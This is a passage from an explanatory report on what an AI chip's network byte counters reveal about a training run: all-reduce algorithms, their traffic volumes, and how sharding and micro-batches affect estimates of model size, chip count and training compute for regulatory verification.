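# What one AI chip's network traffic reveals about a training run: model size, cluster size and total compute

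## Background: how chips train one model together, and what a byte counter records

An AI developer trains a large language model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and those chips spend part of the run sending numbers to one another over a network. Many of them also count the bytes they send. A government inspector or an auditor might want to use these counts to check a developer's claims about a training run, such as how much computing it took. How well this works depends on how closely a byte count is related to the size of the model, the number of chips and the amount of arithmetic. The count is fairly closely related to the size of the model but only very weakly to the number of chips, because under the usual methods each chip sends about the same amount whether a hundred or ten thousand chips take part.

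### Parameters, gradients and steps

A language model computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In English, a token averages about four characters. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows training text through to network traffic, puts Dante's *Divine Comedy* at roughly 125,000 tokens.

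During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and a number called the loss measures how far off the predictions were. The chip then computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so its length is the same whether the chip has processed one sentence or a million. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One update of the parameters is one step.

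The global batch (B) is the number of tokens that go into one training step. Avesani and colleagues say it is usually one to ten million tokens for language models, and about 3.2 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020.

A single chip rarely has enough memory to process so much text at once. In the tutorial's running example, one NVIDIA L40S chip trains a model of about 128 million parameters, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, with a global batch of 524,288 tokens. The chip can handle 32,768 tokens at a time, so it processes sixteen portions and adds up their gradients before changing the parameters.

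### Why one run needs many chips

The small model in that example fits on one chip. Avesani and colleagues then consider a model about ten times as large, with 1.3 billion parameters. Assuming, roughly, that speed falls in proportion to size, the same chip would process about 10,000 tokens per second, so training on 10^12 tokens would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Memory is also a limit. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes before training starts, while an L40S has 48 gigabytes. The gradients, the optimizer's records and the intermediate results often bring the total to between four and ten times the size of the model.

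Data parallelism shortens training by having chips process different text at the same time. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica. For example, two chips might train a model with four parameters. After processing its own text, chip A has the gradient (1, −2, 3, 0) and chip B has (3, 4, −1, 5). If each chip updated its replica using only its own gradient, the run would end with two different models, each trained on only half the text. The chips therefore add their gradients entry by entry, which gives (4, 2, 2, 5), and both apply the same update.

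Summing the two chips' gradients gives the same training step, up to rounding, that one chip would have taken after processing all the text itself. This is because the loss on all the text is the sum of the losses on its two halves, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Many systems use the average instead, which each chip can compute by dividing the sum by two, with no further traffic.

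An all-reduce is an exchange that leaves every chip with the sum of all chips' gradients. NVIDIA's NCCL software library performs all-reduces on the company's chips. In NVIDIA's definition, K chips start with K different arrays and end with K identical ones, in which each entry is the sum of the K original entries at that position. The definition does not specify how the data moves between chips.

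Two smaller operations in succession have the same result. In a reduce-scatter, each chip ends with the finished sum for one piece of the gradient. In an all-gather, each chip starts with one piece and ends with all of them. For the two chips above:

| | Chip A holds | Chip B holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the exchange | (1, −2, 3, 0) | (3, 4, −1, 5) |
| After the reduce-scatter | (4, 2), the sum for the first half | (2, 5), the sum for the second half |
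| After the all-gather | (4, 2, 2, 5) | (4, 2, 2, 5) |

The same logic applies to real gradients, which are longer. When Avesani and colleagues split the batch of 524,288 tokens across eight L40S chips, each chip processes 65,536 tokens and then joins an all-reduce over its whole gradient. That gradient has 128 million entries of two bytes each, or 256 megabytes. This size, called the gradient bytes (G), is the number of parameters a chip holds times the bytes per value. With sixteen chips on the same batch, each would process half as many tokens, but G would still be 256 megabytes.

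Data parallelism alone is not enough when a model is too large for one chip's memory, so developers also split each replica across several chips, which is called model parallelism. For example, GPT-3 has 96 layers, which run in sequence, and eight chips could hold twelve layers each. The gradient for the last twelve layers is irrelevant to a chip that holds the first twelve, so that chip combines gradients only with chips that hold the same layers in other replicas. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* explains that the program sorts chips into process groups and that each exchange takes place within one group.

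The group size (n) is the number of chips in one gradient exchange, and the cluster size (N) is the number of chips in the whole run. With m chips per replica, N = m × n. For example, 16 replicas of 8 chips each make a cluster of 128 chips, but each gradient exchange involves only 16 of them.

### Total training compute

Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, over all its chips. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. For a dense language model, in which every parameter acts on every token, a short rule gives a good estimate:

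$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter per token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out the count for a single layer. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two operations because the chip multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes four. Two are used to find how the loss depends on the layer's input, which is needed to continue the calculation into the previous layer. The other two are used to find how the loss depends on the parameter, and only these produce the numbers that the chips later exchange.

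In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the chip also compares the tokens of a sequence with one another. The rule omits this work because the comparisons involve no parameters. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) puts the extra work per layer at s/(6h) of the rest, where s is the length of the sequence in tokens and h is the number of values that represent one token. For a model like GPT-2, with s = 1,024 and h = 768, that is 22%. For a much larger model with s = 4,096 and h = 16,384, it is about 4%, though very long sequences raise the share again. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the rule with a detailed count for models of several sizes and found the differences too small to affect its analysis.

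The rule also differs from the actual operation count when developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, as in the Megatron-LM paper. The hardware then runs the forward pass twice and performs 8 operations instead of the 6 in the rule. At ordinary sequence lengths, the rule can therefore be off by some tens of percent. An error of that size matters for a run close to a legal limit but hardly affects the result for one ten times above or below it.

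Training the model of 1.3 billion parameters on 10^12 tokens takes 6 × 1.3 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A single chip performing 7.8 × 10^13 operations per second would finish in 10^8 seconds. A thousand such chips, if they lost no time to communication, would finish in about 28 hours, and C would be the same. Adding chips raises C only if the run also processes more tokens.

Each step processes B tokens, so the total number of tokens is B × steps, and the rule becomes C ≈ 6 × parameters × B × steps. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this form to put models of different sizes on one scale. The worked case takes a million steps with a global batch of a million tokens.

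### Why outsiders want to know the total

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model may be able to do, and their thresholds apply to the whole run. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for its developer, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a US federal order, Executive Order 14110, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025. The EU threshold is nearly 1,300 times the compute in the worked case above.

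A developer can calculate its own C from its records, but anyone else has to take the developer's word or find evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines hardware as a source of that evidence. One of its proposals is a chip with tamper-resistant meters that sign their own readings. The paper also notes that, even with better meters, an auditor who does not know which chips a run used cannot tell whether the developer left some out of the report. Run membership is the record of which chips worked on the same training run.

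### What a byte counter records

A byte counter is a register, which stores one number, that adds up the bytes a chip sends or receives over a link. AI training chips already have these counters because engineers use them to find where a program loses time. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, which lists what the company's monitoring software can read, includes byte counts for NVLink, which connects NVIDIA chips directly to each other, and for PCIe, which connects a chip to the rest of its server. Rahman and Tajdari sampled PCIe traffic in both directions once per second, along with seven other signals. They report that these readings are available on every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 and do not measurably slow the work.

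Traffic between servers passes through network cards, which have their own counters. On InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs class infiniband* describes a 64-bit count of the data each port has sent, in units of four bytes. At 50 gigabytes per second, this counter would run for more than forty years before restarting from zero. Other counters have smaller maximums. According to NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums*, the PCIe byte counts can wrap (pass their maximum and restart), so anyone who reads them too rarely will undercount the traffic by whole multiples of that maximum.

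The total also depends on which counter is used. A chip may send part of its gradient over NVLink and part over PCIe, and a count from one link misses whatever went over the other. Some NVLink readings cover only the data, while others include protocol overhead. Gradients also share the links with other traffic, such as the intermediate results that pass between the chips of a split replica. The total includes all of this traffic and doesn't show what each byte was for or where it went. Network equipment is little help in finding the destination, because network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them, as O'Gara and colleagues note.

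A running total of bytes doesn't show how the traffic was spread over time. If a chip's total rises by one terabyte in a day, the traffic could have been a thousand bursts of one gigabyte or ten thousand bursts of 100 megabytes. Time-stamped readings at short intervals could distinguish these cases because training traffic is regular. Bursts alternate with stretches of calculation in which the chip sends little or nothing, and the gradient exchange happens once per step, so an observer who could pick out that exchange could count the steps. NVIDIA's *high frequency primary telemetry fields* provide such readings for network ports, with a timestamp and the bytes that passed in each sampling period.

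Speed readings are a weaker record of traffic than running totals, because a burst between two samples raises the total but doesn't appear in the sampled rates. AMD's *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring* lists both an accumulated PCIe total and the transfer rate at the moment of sampling.

The sparsest record an inspector could have is one chip's running total of bytes sent, with no timestamps and no list of the other chips in the run. To estimate the run's total compute, C, the inspector would have to infer from that total how many tokens all the chips processed.

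## Proof: why each chip sends about twice its gradient, however many chips take part

An inspector can work out the number of chips from one chip's byte count only if that count varies with the number of chips. The count depends on how the all-reduce moves the data, which the definition of all-reduce does not specify. Avesani and colleagues therefore distinguish the size of the gradient, which depends on the model, from the traffic, which also depends on the exchange method and the network. The per-chip volume (v) is the number of bytes one chip sends in one step to combine gradients. Dividing v by the gradient's size in bytes (G) removes the effect of model size. The ratio v/G depends on the method and possibly on the group size n.

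### Four chips in a ring

In a ring all-reduce, the chips form a circle and each one sends only to the next. Patarasuk and Yuan (2009), in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, built the method from two known parts, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, both around the same ring. Four chips are enough to show how it works. Chips A and B hold the gradients from the earlier two-chip example, and C and D are new.

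| Chip | Gradient |
| --- | --- |
| A | (1, −2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 4, −1, 5) |
| C | (2, 1, 4, −3) |
| D | (3, 2, 1, 6) |
| Sum | (9, 5, 7, 8) |

Each chip cuts its gradient into four pieces. Here a piece is a single number, but in a real run it would be a quarter of the gradient's entries. The next table lists the piece and value sent in every message of the exchange.

| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A |
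| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | piece 4: 0 | piece 1: 3 | piece 2: 1 | piece 3: 1 |
| 2 | piece 3: 4 | piece 4: 5 | piece 1: 5 | piece 2: 3 |
| 3 | piece 2: 1 | piece 3: 3 | piece 4: 2 | piece 1: 8 |
| 4 | piece 1: 9 | piece 2: 5 | piece 3: 7 | piece 4: 8 |
| 5 | piece 4: 8 | piece 1: 9 | piece 2: 5 | piece 3: 7 |
| 6 | piece 3: 7 | piece 4: 8 | piece 1: 9 | piece 2: 5 |

Piece 1 starts at B, which sends its value, 3, to C. C adds its own 2 and sends 5 to D. D adds 3 and sends 8 to A, which adds 1 to get the finished sum, 9. The other pieces travel in the same way from different starting points, so after three rounds each chip has finished one piece and the reduce-scatter is complete. In rounds 4 to 6, the all-gather, the chips pass the finished sums around the ring and copy them without adding anything.

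Each chip sends six messages, and each message is a quarter of the gradient, so v = 6 × G/4 = 1.5 G. With n chips, there are n pieces of size G/n, and each half of the exchange takes n − 1 rounds. The volume is therefore

$$v = 2(n-1) \times \frac{G}{n} = \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,G$$

The formula also follows from which pieces a chip sends. In the reduce-scatter, A sends every piece except piece 1, which it will finish itself. In the all-gather, A sends every piece except piece 2, which B has already finished. So each chip sends all but one piece of its gradient in each phase. With more chips, each piece is a smaller share of the gradient, so v gets closer to 2G.

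The next table applies the formula to the 256-megabyte gradient of the GPT-2-like model.

| Group size n | v/G | Sent by one chip per step | Sent by all chips per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 256 MB | 512 MB |
| 8 | 1.75 | 448 MB | 3.6 GB |
| 64 | 1.969 | 504 MB | 32 GB |
| 1,024 | 1.998 | 511.5 MB | 524 GB |
| 16,384 | 1.9999 | 511.97 MB | 8.4 TB |

Each additional chip adds 2G to the group's total traffic but also does its share of the sending, so the amount each chip sends hardly changes. Going from 1,024 chips to 16,384 raises the total sixteenfold but raises the amount each chip sends by less than 0.1%.

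When the number of entries is not a multiple of n, the piece size has to be rounded up. Patarasuk and Yuan warn that this can add a lot of traffic if there are few entries per chip. With 128 million entries and 1,024 chips, the rounding adds less than 0.001%.

### Trees, halving and grids

NVIDIA's NCCL library typically uses either a ring or a tree for each all-reduce, depending on factors such as the message size and the layout of the network, according to *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the source code of version 2.19.1.

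In a binary tree, every chip except the root has one parent, and each chip has up to two children. Sums travel up to the root, and the result travels back down. A leaf, which has no children, sends only its gradient, so v = G. An inner chip with two children adds their gradients to its own, sends the sum up, and later sends the result to both children, so v = 3G. The root sends only the result, to two children, so v = 2G. With seven chips, the four leaves send 4G, the two inner chips 6G and the root 2G. The total is 12G, or 1.714G per chip, exactly the ring's figure for n = 7.

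The averages agree for every n because a tree of n chips has n − 1 links, and each link carries G up and G down. But in a single tree the inner chips send three times as much as the leaves, and the exchange cannot finish before they do. NCCL therefore uses two trees, each carrying half the gradient. According to Hu and colleagues, it arranges them so that no chip is an inner chip in both. A chip that has two children in one tree and none in the other sends 1.5G in the first and 0.5G in the second, or 2G in total.

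No chip sends more than 2G, and the whole group sends 2(n − 1)G, which is 2G less than if all n chips sent 2G each. Every link carries half a gradient in each direction, so a chip that sends less than 2G falls short by at least G/2. At most four chips can therefore fall short, however large the group is, and all the others send exactly 2G.

Within one server, NCCL's tree becomes a chain, in which the two end chips send G and the others send 2G. *Snoopie* (2026), a paper on a tool that traces traffic between chips, shows this pattern on eight NVIDIA A100s. The two end chips had less traffic than the others with the tree setting, while all eight had nearly the same amount with the ring setting.

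Recursive halving and doubling reaches the ring's volume in fewer rounds. In the first round of the reduce-scatter, each chip swaps half of its gradient with a partner, so that each of the two is left with one half to sum. In the next round it swaps half of that half with a different partner, and so on:

$$\frac{G}{2} + \frac{G}{4} + \dots + \frac{G}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,G$$

The all-gather reverses these steps and sends the same amount of data again, so v is 2(n − 1)/n × G, as in the ring. For 1,024 chips, this method takes 20 rounds, compared with 2,046 for the ring. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (2024) notes that each chip must send at least n − 1 pieces in a reduce-scatter, whether the exchange takes n − 1 rounds or about log₂ n. When n is not a power of two, halving and doubling needs extra steps. *Swing* (De Sensi, Bonato and colleagues, 2024) cites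 one version that sends up to 1.5 times the minimum.

De Sensi and colleagues also describe a method for chips on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect. Google links about 9,000 of its TPU v5p chips this way. On a 4 × 4 torus, the chips first run a reduce-scatter within each row, and each chip sends 3/4 G. They then run a reduce-scatter within each column, on the quarter of the gradient that each chip has just summed across its row, and each sends another 3/16 G. Together these come to 15/16 G, which is (n − 1)/n × G for n = 16. The all-gather sends the same amount again, so v is the same as for the ring.

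### Why no method of this kind can do better

These methods arrange the chips differently but have the same average volume. Patarasuk and Yuan proved that no method can have a lower average. They first show that n chips must exchange at least 2(n − 1) messages if each holds one number and all need the sum.

Two chips need two messages, one in each direction. The proof shows that each additional chip requires at least two more. Suppose a method works for five chips, A to E, and its last message goes to E. The other four chips must already be able to compute the full sum before that message arrives. Dropping it and removing E's number from the other messages leaves a method that gives A to D the sum of their own four numbers, using one message fewer.

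We can also remove a second message. E must have sent at least one message, or its number could not have reached the other chips. If E's first message contained only its own number, that message is now empty and can be removed, though E may remain as a relay, which the proof allows. If the message also contained other chips' numbers, the chip that received it, say B, can receive and send everything E would have, so the message from E to B becomes unnecessary. Either way, the result is a method for four chips that uses at least two fewer messages. So five chips need at least two more messages than four, and the same argument works for every group size.

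Each entry of the gradient needs its own sum, so the group must send at least 2(n − 1) gradients' worth of data in total. If the n chips share this equally, each sends at least 2(n − 1)/n × G. If some send less, others must send more, so this is a minimum for the average and for the busiest chip. An individual chip, such as one at the end of a chain, can send much less.

Patarasuk and Yuan assume that nobody compresses the data and that the entries are independent, so a chip cannot work out one entry from another. If every chip compressed its values by the same ratio, v would fall by that ratio but still depend on n in the same way. The proof also treats each entry separately, with every message carrying a partial sum of one entry.

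Zhou and Sun (2026), in *On the Computation Rate of All-Reduce*, drop this last restriction and let a message combine several entries in any way. The exact minimum is then unknown. Each chip must still send at least G, because the other chips lack its gradient even if they pool everything they have. For chips with equal links between every pair, Zhou and Sun show that the minimum volume is between G and 2(n − 1)/n × G. With three chips, the range is G to 1.33 G, and they call this case probably the smallest open problem. Better coding could therefore cut the traffic by at most half. If it cut the volume to G, the volume would be the same for every n, and an inspector would learn even less about the number of chips.

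### Switches that do the adding

The minimum of 2(n − 1)/n × G per chip also applies only when the chips do all the sending. Some network switches can add gradients. Each chip then sends its gradient to the switch once, and the switch returns the sum to every chip. This takes 2n gradient-sized messages, slightly more than the minimum of 2(n − 1), but half of them come from the switch and do not appear in any chip's count of bytes sent, so each chip sends about G, whatever the size of the group.

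NVIDIA sells this technology under the name SHARP and says that it halves the data transfer. It is fairly common within servers because, according to NVIDIA's documentation, NCCL turns on the NVLink version by default on systems that support it. Between servers, according to Hu and colleagues, the exchange may continue through switches that add gradients or use a tree.

An inspector who doesn't know whether the switches added the gradients together can be wrong about G by a factor of two. For example, a chip that sends 512 megabytes per step could have a gradient of about 256 megabytes if it is part of a large ring, or 512 megabytes if a switch does the addition.

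Switches help less when the two halves of an all-reduce, the reduce-scatter and the all-gather, run separately, as in sharded training. Zhao and Krishnamurthy (2023) show in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* that summing or copying data in the switches does not reduce the minimum transfer time of either half on its own. In an all-gather, every chip still has to receive the n − 1 pieces it lacks.

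The number of bytes sent can still change if the switch copies each piece for the whole group. A chip then sends only its own piece, of size G/n, which depends strongly on n. In the matching reduce-scatter, the chip sends the pieces that belong to others, about (n − 1)/n × G. The two amounts add up to G, so a running total that covers both halves equally again gives almost no information about n.

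### Methods that would reveal the group size

With some other methods, one chip's volume would be enough to find the number of chips. In the most obvious one, every chip sends its whole gradient to every other chip, so v = (n − 1)G. An inspector who knew G could then find n by dividing v by G and adding one.

Another is latency-optimal recursive doubling. In each round, a chip swaps its entire running sum with a partner. After one round it has the sum of two gradients, after two rounds the sum of four, and after log₂ n rounds the sum of all n. It sends G in each round, so v = G × log₂ n. If the ratio v/G is 10, the group has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, chips. An error of 1% in that ratio would change the estimated number of chips by about 7%.

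In a third possible scheme, a central chip collects all the gradients and sends the sum back to each of the others. The central chip then sends (n − 1)G and each of the others sends G, so an inspector could learn n only by monitoring the central chip.

These methods are slow for large gradients, so developers avoid them. The time for an exchange is mainly a fixed delay for every round plus the number of bytes divided by the link speed. The next table gives estimates for a 256-megabyte gradient and 1,024 chips, ignoring congestion. It assumes links of 50 gigabytes per second and 6 microseconds per round, the delay per hop that Hu and colleagues give for NCCL's large-message protocol.

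| Method | v/G | Rounds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every chip to every other | 1,023 | 1,023 | 5.2 seconds |
| Latency-optimal recursive doubling | 10 | 10 | 51 milliseconds |
| Ring | 1.998 | 2,046 | 23 milliseconds |
| Recursive halving and doubling | 1.998 | 20 | 10 milliseconds |

For a one-kilobyte message, sending the bytes takes almost no time, so the total time depends mainly on the number of rounds. Latency-optimal doubling would need about 60 microseconds and the ring about 12 milliseconds. General-purpose libraries therefore choose a method based on message size. *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*, by Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp, describes how MPICH, a library for supercomputers, uses low-delay methods for short messages and methods that send fewer bytes for long ones.

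Rings are still used because they cause less congestion, although halving and doubling looks faster in the table. In halving and doubling, many partners are far apart, and their messages share links. On a cluster with 128 processors, Patarasuk and Yuan found their ring faster for data above 256 kilobytes. Both methods send the same number of bytes per chip, so the choice between them doesn't affect a byte counter's reading.

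In the NCCL version that Hu and colleagues analysed, all-reduce can use the ring, the tree or four variants that rely on special switch hardware, but none of the methods that reveal n. A developer could still program a different exchange, but with a large gradient it would add a lot of time to every step.

### Working back from bytes to chips

For a ring, an inspector who knows both v and G can solve the formula for n:

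$$\frac{v}{G} = 2 - \frac{2}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2}{2 - v/G}$$

The denominator is the gap between the ratio and 2. In a large group this gap is tiny, so a small error in the ratio can change it completely. Writing r for v/G, a small error Δr changes n by about n²/2 × Δr. Dividing by n and substituting r = 2(n − 1)/n gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\Delta n}{n} \approx (n-1)\,\frac{\Delta r}{r}$$

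A 1% error in the ratio therefore becomes a 7% error in n when n = 8 and a 63% error when n = 64. This rule is accurate only for small errors, so the next table uses the full formula to show which group sizes would fit if the measured ratio could be slightly too low or too high.

| True n | Estimates with an error of up to 1% | Estimates with an error of up to 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.98 to 2.02 | 1.998 to 2.002 |
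| 8 | 7.5 to 8.6 | 7.9 to 8.1 |
| 64 | 39 to 173 | 60 to 68 |
| 1,024 | 91 to no upper limit | 506 to no upper limit |
| 16,384 | 99 to no upper limit | 943 to no upper limit |

For a ring of 1,024 chips, a reading 0.1% too low gives an estimate of about half the true number, and a reading 0.1% too high puts the ratio above 2, where the formula has no valid solution. A reading 1% too low gives an estimate of 91 chips for a ring of 1,024 and 99 for a ring of 16,384, which are almost the same. An inspector can therefore count the chips in a small ring but not in a large one.

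Keeping the error below 1% is also difficult. The formula uses only the ratio of v and G, so the inspector needs to know G as precisely as v and has to exclude all other traffic on the link. NCCL's LL128 protocol, which it typically uses for smaller messages, also adds 8 bytes of markers to every 120 bytes of data. If the counter included them, the ratio for eight chips would rise from 1.75 to 1.867, and the formula would give 15 chips instead of 8. An inspector who knew the protocol could correct for this.

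Assuming the wrong method causes larger errors, even in small groups. In an eight-chip chain, the ring formula gives two chips if the inspector reads the counter of a chip at the end, and an infinite number if the inspector reads one in the middle. With NCCL's double tree, nearly every chip sends exactly 2G at any group size, so even a perfect measurement of one of these chips would not reveal n.

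Because v depends only weakly on the number of chips, an inspector can use it to estimate the gradient's size, G. In a ring of unknown size, G must be between v/2 and v. If the inspector knows that at least eight chips took part, G must be between v/2 and v/1.75. For a volume of 512 megabytes, G would then be between 256 and 293 megabytes.

### Message sizes, rounds and delays

Other features of a ring's traffic depend more strongly on n than the volume does. Each piece has size G/n, so an observer who could see individual pieces could divide G by their size to find n, and a 1% measurement error would cause an error of about 1% in n. The number of rounds, 2(n − 1), rises from 14 with eight chips to 2,046 with 1,024. At 6 microseconds per round, the minimum delay rises from 84 microseconds to about 12 milliseconds.

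In practice, the library's buffers hide much of this. NCCL spreads the data over several parallel channels, each with its own buffer. According to Hu and colleagues, the buffer for large messages normally holds 4 mebibytes (about 4.2 megabytes) in eight slots of 512 kibibytes each, and larger data passes through it in repeated loops. With a 14-gigabyte gradient and 1,024 chips, a piece would be nearly 14 megabytes, far too large for one slot. The observer would instead see roughly v divided by the slot size in slot-sized messages, a number that, like v, barely depends on n.

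When the pieces are smaller than a slot, the library sends partly filled slots, whose size depends on n. For the 256-megabyte gradient and 1,024 chips, a piece is 250 kilobytes. But the size of each message also depends on the number of channels, which NCCL chooses during the run based on the message size, the available bandwidth and other factors. De Sensi and colleagues note that developers also often split a gradient into several smaller all-reduces so that communication can overlap with calculation. An observer who saw only small messages could not tell whether a large group, many channels or a finely divided gradient caused them.

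An observer can work out n from the number of rounds only if they know the method. *GC3* (2022), a paper on a compiler for such exchanges, describes an all-reduce for small messages that takes two rounds at any group size. Each chip receives one piece from every other chip, adds them up and sends the result back to all of them. Each chip sends n − 1 pieces in each round, exactly as much data in total as in the ring method.

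Delay is even harder to interpret because it also depends on where the chips are. Hu and colleagues considered a formula for each method's running time but decided against it because too many factors mattered. For example, four chips in one server have very different speeds and delays from four chips in separate servers.

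## Accounting: how sharding and model parallelism change what the bytes stand for

When chips combine their gradients in a single all-reduce, an inspector can estimate the size of the gradient to within a factor of two from one chip's traffic volume per step. To infer the model's size from that estimate, the inspector must assume that the chip holds the whole model and sends only gradients. Large training runs rarely meet these conditions, because developers spread the model over many chips to save memory, and the chips then also send parameters and intermediate results. As a result, models of very different sizes can produce the same byte count.

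### Sharding: sending parameters as well as gradients

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter for a model trained in 16-bit numbers with Adam, a common optimizer. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each. The other twelve hold the optimizer state, which consists of a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages of its gradients. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. In plain data parallelism, every chip stores an identical copy of all 120 gigabytes.

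Sharding removes this duplication by giving each of the n chips a share to store. ZeRO does this in three stages. With 64 chips, stage 1 divides the optimizer state, which lowers the memory per chip to 31.4 gigabytes. Stage 2 also divides the gradients, which lowers it to 16.6 gigabytes, and stage 3 also divides the parameters, which lowers it to 1.9 gigabytes.

Stages 1 and 2 send exactly as much as a plain all-reduce. In the earlier example with two chips, the reduce-scatter left chip A with the summed gradient for the first half of the parameters and chip B with the sum for the second half. Under plain data parallelism they would now exchange these sums. Under stage 2, A updates the first half of the parameters, B updates the second half, and they exchange the updated parameters instead. For a model with P parameters on n chips, each chip sends P × (n − 1)/n gradient values in the reduce-scatter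 and the same number of parameter values in the all-gather:

$$\text{values sent in stages 1 and 2} = 2P \times \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In stage 3, no chip stores all the parameters. Before the forward pass reaches a layer, the chips gather that layer's parameters, and they discard them once they have used them. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and needs the same parameters again, so the chips gather them a second time. With the reduce-scatter of the gradients, that makes three exchanges:

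$$\text{values sent in stage 3} = 3P \times \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Rajbhandari and colleagues give the totals as 2P and 3P. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) derives them with the factor (n − 1)/n, which lowers the total by 1.6% for 64 chips. The ring formula has the same factor, so sharding does not make it easier to work out the number of chips.

PyTorch, a widely used training library, calls its version fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP. PyTorch's *FullyShardedDataParallel* (2022) documents the older interface, and its *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024) documents the newer one. Their settings correspond to the ZeRO totals as follows, and each total must still be multiplied by (n − 1)/n.

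| Older setting | Newer setting | Exchanges in one step | Values sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NO_SHARD | – | All-reduce of gradients | 2P |
| SHARD_GRAD_OP | reshard_after_forward = False | One all-gather of parameters, one reduce-scatter of gradients | 2P |
| FULL_SHARD | reshard_after_forward = True | Two all-gathers of parameters, one reduce-scatter of gradients | 3P |

A real run can fall between these totals. By default, the newer interface discards each layer's parameters after the forward pass but keeps those outside the layers, such as the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The chips gather the kept parameters only once. In GPT-2 the embeddings make up nearly a third of the 124 million parameters, so each chip would send about 2.7P values instead of 3P. In a much larger model the embeddings are a small share, so the total would be close to 3P.

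Another setting, HYBRID_SHARD, applies full sharding within each server and keeps a complete set of parameters in every server, so the result depends heavily on which counter the inspector reads. In a cluster of 128 servers with eight chips each, a chip sends 3P × 7/8, or 2.63P, values within its server. It then combines its eighth of the gradient with the chips in other servers that hold the same eighth, which takes another 2 × 127/128 × P/8, or 0.25P, values. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, the chip sends 42 gigabytes per step over NVLink and only 4 gigabytes over the network. An inspector who had only the network reading and assumed full sharding across the whole cluster would estimate about 660 million parameters.

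### Micro-batches: gathering the same parameters again and again

Micro-batches are the portions of text that a chip processes one after another before it updates the parameters. Let *a* be the number of micro-batches in a step. In plain data parallelism, *a* doesn't affect traffic, because the chip takes part in only one all-reduce per step.

Under full sharding, the chip needs the parameters twice for every micro-batch and discards them each time, so there are 2a all-gathers per step. PyTorch lets developers switch off gradient exchange until the last micro-batch, which leaves one reduce-scatter and a total of 2a + 1 exchanges. According to the documentation of the older PyTorch interface, this takes more memory because every chip has to hold a full gradient in the meantime. For the model with 7.5 billion parameters, that is 15 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. A developer who cannot spare the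 memory can have the chips exchange gradients after every micro-batch, which makes 3a exchanges.

The next table gives the values that a chip sends in one step, as multiples of P × (n − 1)/n.

| Method | General | a = 1 | a = 4 | a = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain data parallelism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stage 2, gradients exchanged after every micro-batch | a + 1 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Full sharding, gradients exchanged once | 2a + 1 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
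| Full sharding, gradients exchanged after every micro-batch | 3a | 3 | 12 | 48 |

Developers can also avoid much of the repetition if they have memory to spare. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a run that does this for the model's experts, which are groups of parameters. Under the default settings, the chips would gather the experts' parameters twice per layer for every micro-batch. Instead, they keep these parameters after each backward pass for the next micro-batch. In 22 of the 51 layers that contain experts, they also keep them between the forward and backward passes, so they gather them only once per step. By the same count, the other 29 layers need a + 1 gathers. The rest of the model follows the default. A single chip's traffic in this run therefore includes parameters gathered once, a + 1 times and 2a times, and no single multiple of P describes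 it.

Regathering also makes the volume depend on the number of chips in a new way. With a fixed global batch, adding chips leaves fewer micro-batches for each, so each chip regathers the weights fewer times per step. The GPT-2-like model of Avesani and colleagues uses sixteen micro-batches per global batch. If the chips used full sharding and exchanged gradients once per step, each would send 1,728 megabytes per step with four chips, 1,120 megabytes with eight and 720 megabytes with sixteen.

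This is of limited use to an inspector. From the volume, P and the micro-batch size, the inspector could calculate a, and so the number of tokens this chip processes in a step. To calculate the number of chips, they would also need the global batch size, B. But if they knew B, they could calculate training compute without the number of chips, since C ≈ 6 × P × B × steps.

### From values to bytes per parameter

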